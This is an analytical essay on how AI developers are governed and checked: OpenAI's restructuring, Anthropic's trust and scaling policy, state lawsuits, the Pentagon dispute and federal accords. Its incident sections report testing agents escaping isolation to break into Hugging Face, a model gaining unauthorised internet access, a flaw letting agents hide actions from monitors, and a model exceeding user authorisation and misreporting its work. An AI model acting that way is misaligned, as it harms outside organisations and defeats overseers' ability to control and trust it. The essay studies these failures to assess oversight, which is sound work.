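In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times their investment in the first round, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive.

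OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. They never fully explained their reasons, so the episode is weak evidence about whether Altman had neglected safety. It does show that legal control is weak when the staff can leave and a rich investor will hire them. Many employees also had a financial stake in the company, so they had a reason besides loyalty to want Altman back.

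Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to this crisis. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024. Under state law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

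In October 2025 both officials declined to oppose the revised plan. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Investors now hold ordinary shares, and their returns are no longer capped.

This is good evidence that public officials in a democracy can change how an AI developer governs itself, but the officials did not restore the old arrangement. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, the charitable mission came ahead of profit in every decision before 2025 and now does so only in decisions about safety and security.

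### Who can stop an OpenAI release

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains that state's conditions, which largely match Delaware's. The foundation owns a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, however small its stake in the rest of the company, and it can also remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

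The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The committee already had this power, so the attorneys general protected an existing safeguard.

Leaving aside the federal government, five parties could now stop a release:

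| Who | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company management | Withhold any model | Competes for customers and investors |
| The company's board | Overrule management | Many of its directors may also sit on the foundation's board |
| The foundation's safety committee | Halt a release or demand more safeguards | Depends on the company's staff for information |
| State attorneys general | Ask a court for an order | Learn about most problems from the company |
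| A court | Order the company to stop | Slow, and someone has to prove a violation |

The overlap between the two boards is the most obvious flaw. Delaware requires only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so the others can serve on both and supervise themselves. California addresses this with annual training to remind them that their duty is to the mission, which seems unlikely to help much in a real conflict. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the critic Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

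The foundation must also give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as selling control of the company, altering its mission or moving its headquarters out of the state. The notice rule doesn't cover the release of a dangerous model. The headquarters clause has nothing to do with safety, and it shows that an attorney general bargaining with a large employer must also consider local jobs.

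Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a rival, asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion claim after about two hours (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury found that he had sued too late, and it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Free Press Journal).

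So OpenAI won without any court deciding how far a nonprofit's founding mission binds the company that grows out of it. The claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust had to be filed within three years. That is a short time for outsiders to notice a gradual change of purpose, and most of them would have no right to sue anyway.

### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and in 2023 it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one of the company's five directors at first and a majority over time. They choose their own successors, much as the board of a civil research group does.

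The trust avoids one of OpenAI's problems, since the trustees don't run the business they are supposed to watch. But they can only choose directors and cannot directly halt a release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. As far as outsiders know, the trustees have never tried to stop a model, so nobody can tell whether they would do better than OpenAI's board did in 2023.

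Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has had more visible effects. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels modeled on biosafety levels, with stricter standards for security and deployment as models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't meet those standards in time. In May 2025 it applied the third level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It wasn't yet sure that the policy required this, but it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons capable of mass casualties.

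Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer has to pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. It promises instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The company's main reason is that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious and fits the race models fairly well, since one team's restraint does not make a rival's AI safer.

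Critics see the change as the end of voluntary pauses. The old promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt Anthropic, while the new one applies mostly when stopping would do the company little harm. Every leading developer can say that a rival is close behind. If all of them make their caution depend on having a lead, none of them will pause in a close race, which is when pausing matters most. Anthropic's defenders could reply that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that the company would have broken. That may be true, but it would mean that the original promise was never as strong as it looked.

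OpenAI had already made a similar exception. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Both companies therefore let a rival's conduct weaken their own rules, which counts against the hope that several developers will keep one another safe.

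### The break-ins of July

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to the company's technical report, and announced this the next day, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. Bonta alleges that the company also ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were getting out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI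 over Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI's formal powers over releases would not have helped, because the model at the centre of the attack was still in testing. The safety committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment, but a committee of outside directors can't watch thousands of experiments as they run. Preventing this kind of danger therefore depends almost entirely on engineers, monitoring software and the people who decide how much to spend on both.

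OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement far worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones has a reason to be critical, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this criticism comes from the investigators themselves.

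Even so, the investigation was useful because METR and OpenAI both published detailed reports in August, which outsiders could compare. A secret state project might have had the same accident without outsiders learning who was responsible. It's less clear that private ownership was why they found out, because Hugging Face would probably have reported the attack whoever had built the agents.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment may have led Anthropic to check its own records, which would be a benefit of having several developers. But the public heard nothing about Anthropic's incidents for about three months.

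### Pauses and a cancelled release

Both companies stopped some of their work in the following weeks.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outside parties and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
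| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It shelved the model |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the August pause. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can mistake a reorganisation for a disbanding, so the Financial Times report alone doesn't show that OpenAI cut its safety work.

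The August pause did not delay OpenAI for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The framework led OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, but the company still began releasing Astra two days later.

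The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. While training was suspended, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, and the company fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

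Three weeks later METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. OpenAI decided by itself when its systems were safe enough to resume training, whereas a regulator that closes an unsafe factory would normally inspect it before letting it reopen.

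Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive of these decisions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in accurately reporting what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she describes a trade-off in which a model that is too careful to stay within its instructions may give up when a task gets difficult. The new model was less likely to give up than earlier ones.

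OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals were launching new models, so the decision was more than public relations. But it also made commercial sense. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work, and several state governments were already asking questions about OpenAI's agents. The case shows that a company will hold back a model when safety, sales and legal risk all give it reason to, but it doesn't show what the company would do with a model that endangered the public while working very well for its customers.

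### Calls to slow down

Executives and staff both called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators in their offices and coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman agreed the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment.

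At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They were a minority of the company's thousands of employees, but some had skills that would be hard to replace. Many employees own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to want faster progress and makes the signers' support for a slower pace more convincing. It's hard to tell what the petition achieved because OpenAI was also dealing with incidents, investigators and Amodei's proposal at the time.

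David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he complained that rushing from one launch to the next left the company too little room for care. He thinks AI companies need overlapping safety systems like those of a nuclear power plant, and that new laws alone won't be enough.

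In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the safety committee and two other oversight bodies, they say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Both believe their contact with outsiders was part of their job. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

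OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with the safety concerns the three had raised, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. It also says it agrees with them that people must be able to monitor advanced models. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and a company needs rules about who may share confidential material. But the dismissals may have a bad effect on other employees even if OpenAI was right in all three cases. Investigators who get only six days on site need insiders to tell them where to look, and insiders will be less willing to do so if they don't know what they could be fired for.

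The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would take little effort and help both sides. They also asked the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to give evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

### The assessors and the lawsuit

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they divide the work as follows:

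- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of post-training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

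OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo's terms are the clearest example. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

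These terms are better than those of most corporate audits, in which the client can keep the whole report private, but they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI acted at all, but worries that it is retreating from the promise. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the weaker terms of the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's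 promise.

Limiting access is reasonable because an assessor with an employee's permissions could leak a model's weights or trade secrets. That risk would justify vetting the assessors and making them work on site, but not letting OpenAI pick the witnesses.

California sued OpenAI on the same day. Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of state attorneys general who demanded information about the July attack.

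California's suit claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without enough control. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of doing so knowingly. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had been open about what went wrong. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

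California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has reported as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people who read a misleading statement, and then the total could be far larger. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

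California is suing OpenAI even though the company contributes to the state's finances. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is therefore decent evidence that a democratic government can act against its own financial interest. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but the suit names only OpenAI.

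### What restrained the companies

OpenAI's charter seems to have restrained the company less than its complicated structure would suggest. The board's one dramatic use of its powers failed within a week. The conditions of 2025 may have made managers more careful, but there is no public sign that the safety committee ordered any of the pauses or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's charter may have mattered in choosing leaders who wanted a scaling policy, but it did not stop them from removing the policy's strongest promise.

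Concern for reputation, the usual explanation for why companies act after a scandal, fits the August pauses better than the September one. OpenAI's count of 11 days puts the start of its pause at about 20 September, several days before the public heard about the incident that caused it. Fear of later exposure could still explain this, because Hugging Face had shown how an accident inside a laboratory can become public. Fear of prosecutors could also explain it, as could engineers who thought continuing was reckless. OpenAI probably had a mixture of these reasons, and the public record isn't enough to separate them.

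Competition both strengthened and weakened the companies' safeguards. Amodei's pledge led Altman to make the same one within a day, though OpenAI's first programme fell short of it. Anthropic also gave competition as its reason for no longer promising to pause. Copying a rival's safeguard was easy when it meant providing some office space and facing some awkward questions, but neither company has agreed to stop for long enough to lose its competitive position.

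Outside investigators and the law revealed more about what had happened than either company's internal checks did, but they could not act quickly. METR had no power to stop anything. The attorneys general won their structural changes after a year of negotiation, and the lawsuit came four months after the attack. On this evidence, private developers in a democracy do face real checks, but most of them take effect after the harm has occurred.

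### Incidents that nobody reported

These cases are a poor sample of AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their failures than most companies do, which makes them look worse than rivals that may have kept quiet. Google, Meta and xAI might have had fewer incidents, or they might have looked less hard for them. There is also no comparable record from a university, a civil research group or a state laboratory with equally capable agents, so the cases can't show whether those institutions would have done better or worse.

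The record also omits cases where restraint worked. If an engineer talked a manager out of a dangerous training run, no reporter would know about it. This omission could make companies look more careless than they are.

Undisclosed incidents are a bigger problem. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it also supplied the figure of 80 losses of control. Both numbers depend on how thoroughly it searched. Hugging Face, one of the victims, had its own security staff who could notice an attack, but no outsider would notice an agent misbehaving entirely inside an AI company's own network. The flaw that METR and Redwood found could have hidden agents' actions even from OpenAI.

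Embedded assessors could help to estimate what is missing. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. In the same way, if a company finds a incidents, outsiders searching independently find b, and c incidents appear on both lists, the total is roughly

ab/c.

Suppose a company finds 80 incidents and outsiders find 20, 10 of them already on the company's list. The outsiders' numbers are invented. The estimated total is 80 × 20 / 10 = 160, and the two lists together contain 90, so they would miss 70. The true total would probably be higher, because an incident that is hard for one group to find is usually hard for the other too. The method also needs outsiders who can search wherever they like, which OpenAI's current terms don't allow.

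A company's disclosures can be used against it. California learned about the 80 incidents because OpenAI reported them, and then cited them in its lawsuit. Bonta can reasonably say that reporting the incidents doesn't excuse the conduct. But other developers may conclude that it's safer not to look for incidents, or not to record the ones they find. Airlines and hospitals have dealt with this problem by giving limited legal protection to people who report mistakes promptly, while still punishing those who conceal them. A similar rule for AI companies would make their records more useful and help outsiders tell careful developers from secretive ones.

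## Case reports on governments and private developers

The case for civil developers assumes that a private company can refuse a government that wants to misuse AI, and that a democratic government can stop a company that endangers the public. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the best evidence on whether a company can refuse. The evidence on whether governments can stop companies is more scattered, because American and European authorities use orders, laws and voluntary agreements.

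### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Most of the facts of the dispute come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon's terms allowed some sensitive uses, such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

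Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word. The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another supplier.

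On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky for the military to buy and the second that the military needs it.

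Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post that called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

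OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon during the dispute, although Sam Altman had said in February that he shared Anthropic's red lines. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, the contract allows "all lawful purposes". It rules out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, so this limit is much weaker than Anthropic's.

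Having several developers therefore made it easier for the government to get around one company's refusal. Hegseth made this point to Anthropic when he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. However, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a court brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

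### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim decision | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
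| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government backed away from Michael's warning. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

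Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling was narrower than some of its language suggests. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The Washington court deferred more to the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour. The majority held that the 2018 Act does not require bad intent. It was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military needed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the Act did require malice, as Section 3252 does.

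The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused requests from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and found them of little significance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem after learning of it. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

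The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every large model is a black box in this sense, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any developer it fell out with.

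Both courts could be right about the statutes, which are worded differently. They disagree more directly about free speech, because they reached opposite conclusions about the same few weeks of events. A company that criticises the government therefore can't be sure how well the Constitution protects it.

The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude now risk legal trouble and disruption. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked on 13 October for the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably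 agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael saying on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". The military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks broke down.

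Anthropic survived and raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This is good evidence that a private developer in a democracy can defy its government and stay in business. But Anthropic needed help from a court, where Lin suspended the broadest measures within four weeks. Anthropic estimated that those measures would otherwise have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A university laboratory or a small nonprofit would have had less money for lawyers and fewer other customers.

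### Who may set limits on military use

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief in Washington supporting the government. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Elected officials and their appointees, unlike a company's executives, are accountable for how the country fights.

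Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, soldiers might have to wait for an executive's permission in an emergency, and no military could sensibly accept that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But the policy alone could cause this problem if an emergency required a use it forbids.

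Anthropic holds that the military makes military decisions, but that a supplier may still refuse to sell its product for uses the product can't safely serve. This is convincing for autonomous weapons, because a model's reliability is a technical matter that its developer understands better than most officials do, and because Amodei did not rule out such weapons forever.

It is less convincing for domestic surveillance. How much surveillance to accept is a political question, and legislators have a better claim to answer it than Amodei does. But Congress hasn't answered it for AI. Until it does, the decision rests with the Pentagon under "all lawful uses" or with Anthropic under its own terms, and voters have little say either way. The most democratic solution would be for Congress to write limits on both uses into law.

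The public also can't hold officials to account for secret uses of AI. The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon at least brought the issue into the newspapers and then into court. If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth could have changed the usage policy with a memo, and there might have been no lawsuit.

Michael also argues that Anthropic's terms are incompatible with the Pentagon's supply chain because so many Pentagon contractors develop weapons. That is a sensible reason not to buy Claude for weapons work, but it doesn't justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude in an unrelated civilian business. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority to do that.

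The government's response may matter most for its effect on other developers' safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials from administrations of both parties. They argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. Evidence for this prediction is limited so far. OpenAI accepted looser terms than Anthropic's, but possibly to win the contract rather than out of fear of a designation.

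### The export-control action

The government has faster ways to restrain a company than a procurement ban. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That month the Commerce Department acted under export controls, and Anthropic suspended two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

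This case shows that a democratic state can stop a powerful company within days. No one with formal power to halt a release at OpenAI has publicly done anything comparable. The case also weakens the argument that a government must own AI developers to control them, because the Commerce Department didn't need to own any shares.

However, the power belongs almost entirely to the executive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the law that courts ordinarily use to review agency decisions. Lin used that law when she called the supply-chain designation "arbitrary and capricious". A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution, but it has fewer grounds for a challenge than Anthropic had against Hegseth.

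There is a decent case for allowing this, because if a model can break into most of the world's computers, waiting months for a judge could defeat the purpose. But an official could use the same power against a company whose politics the president disliked, and if the reasons were secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether an order was justified. One compromise would be to let emergency orders take effect immediately but expire after a few weeks unless a judge approved them.

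### The neutrality order

Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model should be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. It should also be ideologically neutral, so developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

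Agencies enforce the order through contracts. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing things like system prompts and evaluations, without handing over the model's weights.

The order is much narrower than China's content rules because it covers only what the government buys. A company can still sell any lawful model to everyone else. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts may also adjust the model it sells to the public.

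The bigger problem is deciding what counts as neutral. The order's main example of a forbidden ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which conservatives usually oppose and progressives usually support. Federal agencies that answer to the president decide what qualifies. Neutral-sounding wording gives a company little protection if the president calls the company "woke" and cuts it off, as Trump did to Anthropic seven months after the order. Some of the disclosures could still be useful if agencies published them, since outsiders could check the instructions suppliers had given their models.

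### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026 the administration had moved towards letting companies police themselves. On the 29th, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- controls to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into other systems
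- an internal team to make sure that those controls work
- audits by an outside firm
- oversight by the company's board

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody can take a company to court for breaking it. The companies also hire their own auditors, so an auditor that is too strict may lose a client.

The companies have since met officials and, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee that will judge their compliance with the accord should meet by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier for journalists to notice a broken promise, but the accord still has no penalty for breaking it.

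A voluntary promise could gain some legal force indirectly. If California wins its claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, a company that advertised audits it never carried out might face a similar suit.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

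The Force is supposed to consult companies, consumers and religious groups, and Crowell & Moring says it will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. None of its announced duties lets it give orders to companies. But its members can use the powers of their own agencies, and a company negotiating with the Pentagon may be dealing with an official who also helps write national AI policy.

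The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it announced in November. According to the National Law Review, the task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI, and prosecutors must notify it, when asked, before they open cases or seek charges. They are not expressly required to get its approval. The task force has the prosecutors and courts that the Force lacks, but its instructions also include promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation".

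The new task force also absorbs one that Attorney General Pam Bondi created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal executive could therefore remove legal limits that states have placed on AI companies and offer only a voluntary accord in their place.

### Laws in the European Union and Illinois

The European Union has much stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and tell the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

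The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion.

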